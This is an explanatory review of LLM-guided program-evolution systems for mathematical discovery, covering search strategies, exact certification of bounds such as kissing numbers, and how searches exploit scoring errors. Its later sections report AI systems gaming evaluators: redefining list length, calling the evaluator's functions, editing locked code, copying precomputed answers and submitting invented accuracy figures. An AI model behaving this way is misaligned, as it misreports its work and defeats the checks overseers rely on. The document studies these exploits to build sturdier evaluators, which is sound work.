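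Mathematicians already knew that when q is a perfect square, one can leave out about q^(3/2) points. Georgiev and colleagues first ran AlphaEvolve without telling it this, and its constructions left out only on the order of q log q points. They then repeated the experiment, adding to the prompt only that a construction leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually found several that matched the known result. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, this raises the number of points left out from about 94,000 to about 1,030,000.

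The hint didn't include a method for building the set. It may have kept the search from settling too early, or it may have led the model to recall a published construction; the experiment doesn't show which. Either way, someone had to know the answer to give the hint, so nobody could confidently give one for an open problem.

Hints in the prompt can also distort comparisons between systems. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on the 26-circle problem. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt suggests varying the circle sizes, using the corners and trying particular optimisation routines. All three runs with that prompt reached the system's published result, compared with one of three runs given a plain description of the problem.

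### How much the search strategy contributes

AlphaEvolve and its open-source relatives have elaborate rules for choosing which earlier programs to show the model, and some evidence suggests that these rules matter. Graphcore's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of the original paper, reports that results became significantly worse when the team removed evolution and gave the model the starting program every time. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), the full method beat a simpler evolutionary loop and a version with no evolution. In *DeltaEvolve* (2026), performance collapsed when the system chose earlier programs at random instead of taking the best ones, even though the prompt still included those programs' scores.

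These experiments mostly show that it helps to give the model good programs to work from, which a very simple rule can do. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) used a greedy search that always asks for changes to the best program so far as their baseline, and added the components of more complicated systems one at a time. They compared 30 strategies on three mathematical problems with four models, using 3.1 million model calls in total. For each problem and model, every strategy got the same number of calls.

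No strategy was significantly better than the greedy baseline overall. The most successful one worked from the best program 80 per cent of the time and from a random earlier program otherwise. Taken alone, its result had a 2.3 per cent probability of arising by chance, but this rose to 68 per cent after correcting for the likelihood that the best of 30 strategies would look good by luck. The complete recipe of OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, ranked last. With only five runs per strategy on each problem and model, the study could have missed modest differences. Its largest model had 120 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for frontier models.

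Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, reached a record with essentially the same greedy rule. In each round, an open model with 20 billion parameters wrote 512 variants of the best program. After 14 rounds and less than five hours on eight GPUs, the 26 radii summed to 2.635983085, compared with 2.635862756 for AlphaEvolve.

A more radical test is to remove feedback altogether and ask the model to solve the problem from scratch each time. Gideoni and colleagues found that, with $20 per problem, this matched or beat a single ShinkaEvolve run on four of nine problems. Comparing equal numbers of attempts is unfair, because a prompt full of earlier programs uses more tokens. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured 16,000 to 39,000 tokens for an evolutionary attempt and 4,000 to 6,000 for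 an independent one. They compared three evolutionary systems with independent sampling on five tasks, using equal numbers of tokens. Evolution's advantage was no more than 5 per cent in 12 of the 15 comparisons, including one in which it was slightly behind.

The other three comparisons were on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Evolution won these by 23 to 28 per cent. Oved and colleagues attribute this to the problem allowing a long series of improvements, in which editing a good program keeps producing better ones. They also note that evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so its advantage may be larger.

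A lead of a few per cent is also large when the aim is a record. On circle packing, evolution beat independent sampling by 1 to 4 per cent, while AlphaEvolve's sum of radii differs from the later record by only about 0.005 per cent. Independent sampling is therefore a reasonable way to get a good answer on a small budget, but setting records on problems like this one seems to require feedback from earlier programs. The case for elaborate rules about which programs to feed back is much weaker.

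Changing a problem's formulation can improve results more than search alone. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve improved the best value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and two simple baselines also stopped at 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the scoring program so that it covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. With the new program, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as that from search alone.

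### Letting an agent run the search

If no fixed strategy is best everywhere, the model could choose its strategy as it works. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) gives this choice to a coding agent, a model that can write and run code on its own. The agent looks up earlier attempts in a database, runs whatever experiments it chooses, and submits a candidate. A separate server, which the agent cannot alter, scores the candidate and returns the result and the number of submissions left. When the agent stalls, or its accumulated text takes too much compute to reread, it records what it has learned and stops. A new agent then starts with an empty context and the same database.

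In one test, AgentDiscover and four rival systems, all using Claude Opus 5, tried to speed up a program on a simulated processor. AgentDiscover got the program down to 1,016 processor cycles for $25, while the best rival reached 1,098 after spending $118. On eleven other tasks, with each system limited to 100 candidates, AgentDiscover led on seven and tied for first on four. The limit restricts AgentDiscover less than it appears to, because its agent can run many experiments before submitting a candidate.

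A more serious weakness is that each result in these main comparisons comes from a single run. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary systems on planning data transfers. The system that ranked last after one run ranked first when each system could keep the best of 40. Farahbakhsh and colleagues advise caution about small margins. They haven't analysed which strategies their agents used, so it is unclear whether the agents invented new ones or applied textbook methods at the right moments.

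### Ten circle-packing records for $28

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes a system of about 400 lines of Python that ran on a home computer. In each round, Claude Fable 5.1 received the best program so far, its results and a list of the last 12 ideas, and wrote a complete replacement. A separate checker rejected any arrangement with even the slightest overlap. The system worked on 12 versions of the circle problem, with 26, 32 or between 101 and 114 circles. After one night, at a cost of $27.72, it held ten new records on Packomania, a website that has collected the best known packings since 1998. The new records exceeded the old ones by 2.4 to 5.4 per cent.

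The model's rewrites account for only a small part of the results. The simple starting program broke all ten records before the model changed anything. Its results on the 12 targets summed to 59.39, and the rewrites raised the sum to 59.98. All but 0.02 of that gain came in the first five rounds, which cost $4.96. The later rounds cost $22.76.

The old records were also weak. The record sum for 102 circles was 5.055, lower than the 5.164 for 101 circles, so adding one tiny circle in a gap of the 101-circle arrangement would have beaten it. The same was true for 103, 105 and 106 circles. For 26 and 32 circles, where many groups had competed, Sander's system came within a millionth of the records but didn't beat them. The ten packings are still records, and they fit the view that these methods do well where few people have looked, but they are poor evidence of how much a model contributes to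 the search.

### The best results and their one-sided bounds

By October 2026, other systems had improved on AlphaEvolve's 2025 values for all five problems in the table, according to figures in Gideoni and colleagues, Beck and colleagues, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues.

| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Best value reported | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation ratio R(f) | Lower | 1.505 | 1.50274 | AgentDiscover |
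| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.96275 | AgentDiscover |
| Erdős's minimum overlap of a function and its complement | Lower | 0.380923 | 0.38077 | AgentDiscover |
| Sum of the radii of 26 circles | Higher | 2.635863 | 2.635983 | Hill Sampling |
| Differences of two sets with few sums | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.21 | Hyra |

Each of these values, like the size of FunSearch's 512-vector cap set, bounds the true answer from one side only. For the autocorrelation problem, let C be the lower limit of R(f) over all allowed functions. The ratio for any allowed function is an upper bound on C, so a search that finds better functions keeps lowering that bound. A lower bound must hold for all of the infinitely many allowed functions. The best lower bound in November 2025 was 1.28, so the total improvement in the upper bound, from 1.50992 to 1.50274, closed about 3 per cent of the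 gap.

Many different searches can stop at the same value even when it isn't optimal. For the uncertainty inequality, four systems that all searched the same restricted class of functions had agreed on 0.3521 before a change of formulation gave 0.3482.

Proving the opposite bound usually takes a different kind of argument, such as counting the orderings in Williamson's hypercube problem. A computer can sometimes search for that argument too. Georgiev and colleagues note that computational methods can produce both upper and lower bounds for the autocorrelation problem, though in many of their 67 problems AlphaEvolve was suited to only one of the two.

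A single construction can still refute a conjecture, such as the claim that the minimum of R(f) was π/2. Terence Tao, who co-wrote the 67-problem study, says in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that mathematicians can now quickly test a proposed inequality for counterexamples before they try to prove it.

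## Turning a floating-point score into a proved bound

AlphaEvolve and its successors compute most of their scores in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits of each number and rounds away the rest. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a test of whether 0.1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3 returns false. Engineers can usually ignore an error that small, but a mathematical bound is either true or false. A score of 1.50274 isn't a proved bound until someone has ruled out that rounding, or a shortcut in the scoring program, produced it.

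### Tolerances and sample points

Programmers usually deal with rounding by allowing a tolerance, for example by accepting two circles that overlap by less than 10^-7. This stops the checker from rejecting valid packings because of rounding, but makes it unsound, because it now accepts slightly invalid ones. New records often beat old ones by margins small enough for this to matter. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents compete on open problems. Its best packing of 21 circles in a rectangle beats the previous one by 1.2 × 10^-7, and a tolerance of 10^-7 would let a search gain more than that without finding a better packing.

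Circle packings are easy to repair. If no two circles overlap by more than δ and none crosses the edge by more than δ, subtracting δ from every radius makes the packing valid. For 26 circles this lowers the sum of the radii by only 26δ.

A score can also fall short of a proof when a condition must hold at infinitely many points but the program tests it only on a grid. The function (x − 0.005)² − 0.00001 is positive at every multiple of 0.01 but negative at 0.005. Georgiev and colleagues list this kind of shortcut among the loopholes in their checkers. On one problem they let AlphaEvolve propose arbitrary functions, and their numerical integration gave some highly irregular ones impossibly high scores. They say they would now use step functions, which are constant on each of n equal intervals.

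If f is a step function, a computer can turn a floating-point score for the autocorrelation ratio R(f) into a proved bound. The integral ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx changes linearly with t between neighbouring grid points, so its maximum occurs at a grid point. The computer therefore needs only finitely many sums and products, and it can calculate R(f) exactly if the heights are fractions. For example, two intervals with heights 1 and 2 give an R(f) of exactly 16/9, or about 1.78, which improves on the constant function's 2.

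### The kissing-number lemma

The kissing number in dimension n is the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. In the plane it is 6, because six coins fit exactly around a seventh. In 1694 Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed whether it was 12 or 13 in three dimensions. It is 12, but nobody proved this until 1953. Mathematicians know the exact value only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In other dimensions they have only lower and upper bounds.

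The centres of the outer spheres lie at distance 2 from the origin, and the spheres don't overlap if every two centres are at least 2 apart. The coordinates of such centres usually involve square roots, which floating-point numbers can't represent exactly, but a lemma avoids this problem.

**Lemma.** Take a finite set of distinct nonzero vectors. If the smallest distance between any two of them is at least the length of the longest, then the unit spheres centred at 2x/|x|, for each x in the set, form a kissing arrangement.

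*Proof.* Take two of the vectors, x and y, with |x| ≥ |y|. By assumption, |x − y|² ≥ |x|². Expanding the left side gives |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y ≥ |x|², so x·y ≤ |y|²/2. Dividing by |x||y| gives cos θ ≤ |y|/(2|x|) ≤ 1/2, where θ is the angle between x and y. Rescaling both vectors to length 2 leaves θ unchanged, and the squared distance between the new centres is 8 − 8 cos θ ≥ 4, so the centres are at least 2 apart.

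If the coordinates are integers, the squared lengths and squared distances are too, and a computer can compare them without rounding. For example, the six permutations of (1, −1, 0) each have squared length 2. The squared distance from (1, −1, 0) to (1, 0, −1) is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and over all 15 pairs the squared distances are 2 (six times), 6 (six times) and 8 (three times). The smallest equals the squared length, so the lemma applies. The six vectors form a regular hexagon in the plane where the coordinates sum to zero, so this proves that the kissing number in two dimensions is at least 6.

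Floating-point rounding can make a strict checker reject the hexagon formed by the same six vectors. Rescaling them to length 2 in double precision, the usual 16-digit format, gives coordinates of 1.414213562373095 instead of √2, and neighbouring centres come out 1.9999999999999998 apart, just under the required 2.

The test in the lemma is sound but incomplete. The vectors (4, 0) and (1, 2) are about 63° apart, which meets the 60° requirement, but the test rejects them because their squared distance, 13, is less than 16, the squared length of the longer vector. Lin (2026), in *New Lower Bounds for Kissing Numbers in Dimensions 32–35 and 37–39*, uses a test that is both sound and complete. It accepts a pair of integer vectors if x·y ≤ 0 or 4(x·y)² ≤ |x|²|y|², which is the 60° condition squared to remove the square roots. It accepts the pair above because 64 ≤ 80.

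### From 592 spheres to 604 in dimension 11

The lower bound on the kissing number in dimension 11 was 582 for about 40 years, until Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592 in 2022. AlphaEvolve raised it to 593 in 2025. The upper bound is 868.

As with the touching cylinders, Georgiev and colleagues scored how close an arrangement came to fitting all 593 spheres, not just whether it did. Their program placed a sphere in each proposed direction at distance 2 from the origin. For every pair of centres at a distance d less than 2, it added a penalty of 2 − d to the loss. A loss of exactly zero would mean a valid arrangement. In practice the team looked for a loss below about 10^-20, small enough that they could use a simple mathematical result to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

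Double precision is too coarse to compute a loss that small from distances near 2. Doubles just below 2 are about 2 × 10^-16 apart, so the computed penalty for a touching pair is either zero or at least that much. Beyond this point, the search has to use more digits.

One way to make the final conversion is to multiply every coordinate by a large number, round to integers and apply the lemma. Rounding makes the lengths slightly unequal, which the lemma allows. *GigaEvo* (2025), which describes an open-source system of the same kind, attributes an integer formulation to AlphaEvolve and uses a stricter version in which all the vectors have the same length. Rounding works if the arrangement has a little slack, but it can fail when many spheres touch exactly, however small the loss is, and then someone has to find the exact positions.

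EinsteinArena's agents had to turn a floating-point score into a proved bound in April 2026, when the target was 594 spheres. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) reports that on 8 April one agent submitted a much better arrangement than any before it, but its spheres overlapped slightly. Another agent replaced the overlap penalty with a sum of squares that standard least-squares software could minimise, which cut the loss from about 10^-10 to 10^-50. The site's operators had to rebuild the scoring program overnight, and it eventually computed with 80 digits.

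Even a loss of 10^-50 doesn't prove that an exact arrangement exists. One would have to exist if the loss could be made arbitrarily small, but a single very small value doesn't show that it can. The agent noticed that most of the inner products between its vectors were extremely close to integers, and it adjusted the coordinates to make them exact. The resulting 594 vectors passed an exact check, which settled the question. The same steps led to 600 spheres. Bianchi and colleagues report that the arrangements from 594 to 600 all shared 496 vectors, and that an agent which studied this common structure then found an arrangement of 604.

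### Records with published certificates

In November, Kamenetsky (2026) rechecked the arrangement in dimension 11 in exact arithmetic and still gave 604 as the record (*Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61*). In dimension 12, *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) found room for an 841st sphere. Records in higher dimensions have changed faster. In September, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a system of AI agents to raise the bounds in 19 dimensions (*Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*), and within six weeks Lin and Kamenetsky had beaten 14 of them. The table lists some of the latest published values.

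| Dimension | Lower bound | Previous bound | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 604 | 593 | Bianchi and colleagues |
| 12 | 841 | 840 | *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* |
| 25 | 197,580 | 197,579 | Yang and colleagues |
| 32 | 352,320 | 347,584 | Lin |
| 38 | 605,322 | 591,900 | Lin |
| 49 | 52,430,388 | 52,430,156 | Kamenetsky |
| 61 | 60,057,914 | 59,898,694 | Kamenetsky |

Lin found the new arrangements by conventional local search, which ran for about a day and a half on four servers with 760 processor cores, plus a laptop. Checking them takes about five minutes on a laptop. A brute-force program, separate from the search code, builds every vector and tests every pair, from 62 billion in dimension 32 to 296 billion in dimension 39. Lin published the data with digital fingerprints so anyone can confirm they are checking the same files.

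A program that uses exact integer arithmetic can still give wrong answers when a number is too large for the space reserved for it. In dimension 38, some of Lin's coordinates have about 18 digits, so the program uses 128-bit integers for their products.

The extra sphere in dimension 25 needed a different technique. Yang and colleagues made room for it by shifting a layer of 552 spheres as a block, and they certified some of the resulting gaps with interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. After every operation, it rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the true value always lies between them. For example, √2 lies between 1.4142 and 1.4143, and √3 between 1.7320 and 1.7321, so their sum lies between 3.1462 and 3.1464, which proves that it is greater than 3.14.

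Interval arithmetic can prove a strict inequality if the interval is narrow enough, but it usually can't confirm an exact equality. For two unit spheres that touch, it would typically return a tiny interval containing 2 for the distance between their centers, which leaves open whether they overlap. Exact arithmetic is therefore the natural choice for spheres that touch, and interval arithmetic for spheres with a gap between them.

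### Logarithms and the matrix-multiplication exponent

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes about n³ operations. The matrix-multiplication exponent ω is the smallest power for which roughly n^ω operations are enough as n grows. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that ω is less than 2.81.

A fast method for multiplying matrices of a given small size is a finite list of coefficients, which anyone can check by multiplying out. Novikov and colleagues tried 54 sizes, and all of AlphaEvolve's methods were exact, with integer or half-integer coefficients. One multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices using 48 multiplications, where the best previous method took 49.

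Bounds on ω itself are harder to certify because they involve logarithms, most of which are irrational. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the upper bound in August from 2.371339 to 2.371177. It uses a 2025 theorem by Josh Alman and others that turns bounding ω into an optimisation problem. Any choice of the parameters that satisfies a certain inequality for a number Ω proves that ω ≤ Ω.

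The team enlarged this problem from about 25,000 parameters to 7 million and wrote a new program to solve it. That program lowered the bound by about 0.000097. They then had AlphaEvolve rewrite the program, which raised the total improvement to 0.000162. Each version ran for about five hours on a GPU.

The program produced a floating-point solution. To certify it, the team rounded the parameters to fractions, did all the ordinary arithmetic exactly, and replaced each logarithm with a fraction slightly above or below it, choosing the side that makes the inequality harder to satisfy. If the inequality holds with these fractions, it also holds with the true logarithms. Such fractions can be found by comparing integer powers. For example, since 2^14 < 7^5 and 7^6 < 2^17, the base-2 logarithm of 7 lies between 14/5 and 17/6. Larger powers give tighter limits.

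The problem involves the maximum entropy H among all probability distributions with the same marginals as a given one, and this maximum has no formula. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The distributions here are over triples of numbers, and the marginals are the probabilities of each value in each position. An upper bound on the maximum is enough, and a second lemma gives one from a near-solution.

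At the true maximum, the logarithm of each triple's probability is a constant plus one term for each of its three positions. If a distribution y has the right marginals but satisfies this rule only to within ε, then by the lemma the maximum entropy is at most H(y) + 2ε. This holds because entropy is concave, so it lies below its tangent at y. Moving from y to another distribution with the same marginals doesn't change the average of the constant and the three terms, so only the errors can raise the tangent. Each error is at most ε and the total change in probability is at most 2, so the tangent rises by at most 2ε.

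When Dupont and colleagues announced the bound, they were still preparing their solution and verification code for release, so outsiders could check the reasoning but could not rerun the certification.

### A fast checker for the search and a slow one for acceptance

Exact checks can be too slow to run on every candidate. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, had this difficulty with MAX-k-CUT, the problem of dividing a graph's points into k groups so that as many edges as possible join different groups. They wanted to prove that even good approximate solutions are hard to find. In September 2025 they showed that for four groups it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 0.987 of the best possible number of edges, down from 0.9883, so no fast method can do this unless P = NP. For three groups they proved 55/57, about 0.965, which was the best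 result by their method but weaker than the record of 16/17.

The proofs use gadgets, which are small graphs that encode equations such as x + y + z = 1 modulo k. Solving many such equations is known to be hard, and the gadgets carry that difficulty over to dividing graphs into k groups. Scoring a gadget with m points by brute force means checking all k^m ways to divide its points. The largest gadget for three groups has 14 points and about 4.8 million divisions, and the largest for four groups has 19 points and about 275 billion.

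The team therefore had AlphaEvolve speed up the checker, and the new versions checked the final gadgets about 10,000 times faster than brute force. The version for three groups did most of its computation with a highly optimised numerical library, while the version for four groups skipped whole families of divisions that could not affect the answer. Scoring a 19-point gadget still took about a second, so brute force would have taken around three hours.

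An evolved checker may be fast because it is wrong, so the team tested each version on graphs from 20 random models and had a second language model examine the code. Either safeguard alone let incorrect checkers through, but the team found by inspection that the two together were enough. Brute force was too slow to compute the correct answers for the larger test graphs, so the team took those answers from earlier evolved versions. An undetected error could therefore have passed from one version to the next.

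Errors in the fast checker don't affect the theorems, because the team rechecked the final gadgets by brute force. The brute-force checker rejects any gadget that the fast checker wrongly accepted. If the fast checker wrongly rejects a good gadget, the search misses a result but proves nothing false. The combined procedure is therefore sound as long as the brute-force checker is. In the kissing-number searches, the floating-point loss serves as the fast checker and exact integer arithmetic as the slow one.

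The slow check must cover the exact object used in the proof. In the four-group case, AlphaEvolve's search used real-valued edge weights, which were then scaled and rounded to whole numbers from 1 to 1,429, so the rounded gadget was the one that needed checking. The slow check protects the result, but it doesn't stop the search from exploiting an error in the fast checker and using all its computing time on candidates that the slow checker will reject.

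## How search exploits errors in the scoring program

A checker that rejects 99.9 per cent of bad candidates can still produce mostly false passes when genuine candidates are rare. If one candidate in a million is genuine, the checker passes about 1,000 bad candidates for each genuine one.

If a fraction p of the candidates is genuine, and the checker passes all of these and a fraction f of the rest, there are f(1 − p)/p false passes for each true one. With one genuine candidate in ten, a checker that passes one bad candidate in a thousand would give about 111 true passes for each false one. A second check lowers f if it rejects some of the bad candidates that the first one passes. Two independent checks with this error rate would together pass only one bad candidate in a million, so true and false passes would be about equally common if one candidate in a million were genuine. But if the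 second check has the same fault as the first, it removes none of the false passes.

### How a false score spreads

This calculation treats candidates as random draws, but an evolutionary search builds on the highest-scoring candidates. An exploit, meaning a candidate that scores well because of an error in the checker or its specification, can outscore every genuine candidate. For example, 26 non-overlapping circles inside a square of side 1 have a total area of at most 1, so the sum of their radii is at most √(26/π), or about 2.877. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports scores above 10^10 on this problem.

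The Vesper system takes 70 per cent of its parent programs from the top fifth of the scores. Each of its islands holds at most five programs, so one program that exploits a scoring error can supply 70 per cent of an island's parents. After every 50 programs, Vesper also copies the best ones to neighbouring islands, which can spread the exploit. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, each new program has to improve on the best construction so far. If a false record is higher than 2.63, a program that improves a real packing from 2.60 to 2.63 looks like a failure.

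### Spikes that an integration routine misses

On the first problem Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve, it found irregular functions that their integration routine evaluated incorrectly. The task was to find a function f that overlaps strongly with a shifted copy of itself. For a shift t between 0 and 1, the overlap is ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx. The score is the smallest of these overlaps divided by (∫ f(x) dx)², and higher is better. Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411, but AlphaEvolve always ended up with a function that scored above 0.411, so those scores had to be wrong.

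A numerical integration routine typically evaluates a function at a limited number of points and treats it as smooth between them, so it can miss a narrow spike. If it missed half of ∫ f(x) dx but measured the overlaps correctly, the score would be four times too high.

The team would now allow only step functions with a fixed step width and bounded heights. Such a function has no spike narrower than a step, and the scoring program can calculate its overlaps exactly, as it can for the autocorrelation ratio. Bounding the heights prevents a separate error, in which the square of a number such as 10^200 is too large for double precision and the computer replaces it with infinity.

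### Outputs of the wrong size or type

Some exploits look like ordinary coding mistakes. A language model's KV cache stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed, and an eviction policy decides which entries to keep when memory is short. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes an evolved policy that ranked the entries but left out the step that cuts the list to the permitted number. It therefore kept every entry, which avoids any loss of accuracy but saves no memory. The researchers made the evaluator check the number of entries, added the missing step to the affected programs and retested them.

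A check on length can fail if the code being scored redefines length. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who set up more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them reported that the system had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". Python lets a programmer define a new type of list and choose what the standard length function returns for it. A scoring program that relies on this function receives whatever number the candidate's code supplies. To prevent this, the scoring program can accept only plain data and count the entries itself.

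### Weak tests and leaked information

Geometers remove the singular points of a shape, such as the point where a curve crosses itself, by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To prove that the process ends, they use a ranking function, a measure of complexity that must keep falling. In February 2026, nobody knew a suitable function for dimension 4 and above in positive characteristic, where the arithmetic treats some prime number as zero. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for one in a simplified simulation. Each candidate function took 26 numbers describing the current state, and its lowest value so far had to fall at least once every five steps.

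In the first few runs, some functions exploited inputs that revealed how long the process had been running. One such input was the number of exceptional divisors, the extra pieces of geometry that blow-ups create. A function that falls whenever this number rises can meet the requirement without measuring complexity. Bérczi's evaluator now runs each function twice on the same inputs and rejects it if the outputs differ. This catches functions that keep their own count of steps, but not functions that read a count from the inputs, because equal inputs still give equal outputs. The final functions still use the total weight of the exceptional divisors, which rises at every step while the simulation keeps blowing up in the same direction. One reason to keep this input is that real resolution algorithms also use the exceptional divisors as a record of earlier steps.

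Weak tests also produced perfect scores. One function had no violations on any of 71 test singularities, but GPT-5.2 Pro then found another singularity where the function went five steps without improving. Bérczi added this and other difficult cases, bringing the total to 100. After about four hours, AlphaEvolve produced a new function with no violations on any of them, which Bérczi presents as a conjecture.

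The search selected the function for its results on these 71 cases, so a perfect result on them is weaker evidence than a perfect result on 71 new cases chosen at random. Even that would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

### Programs that call the evaluator

In the CloudCast task, an algorithm must plan cheap data transfers between cloud providers, and its score is 1/(1 + cost in dollars). Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, found that some programs written by Gemini 3.5 Flash searched the currently running functions for the evaluator's own. The programs then tried to use these functions to test various plans and return the best. Genuine programs levelled off at a score of about 0.01, or a cost of about $99, while the exploits typically scored above 0.015, or a cost below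 about $66.

In circle packing, a search program may use the scoring formula any number of times, because the result is a list of circles that anyone can check. In CloudCast, the result is supposed to be an algorithm that plans from the information it receives. An algorithm that needs the evaluator would be useless outside the test, however cheap its plans were.

Sakarvadia and colleagues discarded every score above 0.015. This filter misses any exploit with a modest score and would also discard a genuine breakthrough. A filter applied after a run also cannot stop the search from using exploits as parents.

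### Lucky scores

A scoring program can be correct on average and still mislead a search if its results are noisy. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Training a probe involves randomness, so the same design can score differently each time. If the scores of 1,000 equally good designs followed a bell curve around their true value, the highest would on average be 3.2 standard deviations above that value.

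The researchers therefore trained each design with several random seeds, since averaging over four seeds, for example, halves the standard deviation. Even so, the evolved probes' gains over the starting design were smaller on the test metrics than in the search scores. The researchers also encountered exploits, and they warn that building a reliable scoring environment takes a lot of work.

### Restricting what a candidate can be

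Restricting candidates to a particular form, such as step functions, removes a whole class of exploits before the search begins. FunSearch's fixed skeleton did this for cap sets by making invalid sets impossible to build. However, permitted candidates can still trigger errors in the scoring program, and a restriction can exclude better answers, as it did on the uncertainty inequality.

A restriction also needs code to enforce it. In the cache-eviction study, comments marked part of the program as locked, but nothing prevented changes to it. In one run, the highest-scoring program included changes to the locked part. The researchers discarded it and reported the best program from almost 200 iterations earlier.

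### Isolating the evaluator

AlphaEvolve can't edit its evaluation function, but the redefined list still worked because the evaluator handled an object that the candidate's code had created. Isolation would be stronger if the candidate ran in a separate process and passed only plain data, such as a file of numbers, to the scoring program. This would stop the redefined list and keep CloudCast programs away from the evaluator's functions. It wouldn't help with the integration error, because a function with a spike can be passed as plain data.

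The best measurement of how well isolation works comes from agents that carry out single tasks, such as cleaning data or speeding up a program. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025. The agents used exploits in 6.5 per cent of runs in an ordinary setup, where grading scripts and related files were stored alongside the agent's own. A hardened setup reduced this to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent.

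The hardened setup combined four measures. Thaman counts strict output formats and protected evaluation files as one measure, which reduced exploits by 41.5 per cent on its own. Restricting file access reduced them by 36.9 per cent. The other two measures were checking each step and randomising intermediate results. In one run in the ordinary setup, OpenAI's o3 copied precomputed answers from a file it found in a neighbouring folder. Without access to that folder, it solved the task legitimately.

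These figures probably understate the problem for an evolutionary search, which produces thousands of candidates and keeps the highest-scoring ones. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, a run of 5,000 candidates would contain about 40 exploits. The rate also rose on harder tasks for every model Thaman tested, from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3, and open research problems are likely to be harder still.

### Recomputing the result independently

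A scoring program should calculate the result itself instead of accepting the candidate's own figure. One of Thaman's tasks asked for a trained model and a report of its accuracy. An agent running DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker, saw that it never loaded the model, and submitted invented figures with an empty model file. The checker accepted them, but a recalculation on hidden data exposed the fabrication.

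Recomputing the score a different way can also catch errors in the scoring program. In the Kakeya needle problem, the goal is to overlap thin triangles so that together they cover as little area as possible. Georgiev and colleagues computed this area with a geometry library, then estimated it by testing many points, either random or on a dense grid. With a million random points in a region of area 1, the typical error of the estimate is at most 0.0005, so this check can reveal large mistakes but can't confirm a tiny improvement. The exact arithmetic used for kissing numbers doesn't have this limitation.

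The team used a similar comparison to check proofs written by Deep Think, another Google AI system. AlphaEvolve had found a set of points in a three-dimensional space over a finite field that contains a line in every direction. Deep Think derived formulas for the sizes of such sets, and the team compared them with the sizes it had computed for several primes. One construction has p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. For p = 5, the formula and a direct count both give 53. In four dimensions, the formula was only approximate, so the team had no exact number to compare and had to check the proof by hand.

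Neither kind of recomputation detects a wrong specification. If the scoring program leaves out a requirement, two correct calculations will produce the same irrelevant number.

### Fresh test cases

Testing a candidate on new cases shows whether it has only adapted to the old ones. Such tests exposed Bérczi's ranking function and the inflated probe scores, and would expose a program that had memorised its answers. They don't detect faults that affect old and new cases alike, such as a leaked step count or a faulty integration routine.

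AlphaEvolve evolved its function on Bérczi's 100 cases, which include the earlier counterexample, so none of them can serve as an independent test of that function. An independent test needs cases that played no part in choosing the function, ideally found by someone trying to make the function fail.

### Reviewing the setup before a run

The AlphaEvolve interface that Bäuerle and colleagues studied includes a critique agent, a language model that checks the problem statement, starting program and scoring program for known kinds of loophole. Users can also test the setup in a sandbox and look at pictures of the resulting constructions. These checks take little time compared with a run that may last several days.

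Bäuerle and colleagues say the critique agent was good at finding common loopholes, but that exploits still often appeared during runs. They acknowledge that evidence that their tools work is limited, and they don't report exploit rates with and without the agent. The agent's prompt lists patterns the AlphaEvolve team had already seen, so it is less likely to detect a new kind of exploit. The mathematicians typically started with short runs, looked at what the system was doing, corrected the scoring program and started again.

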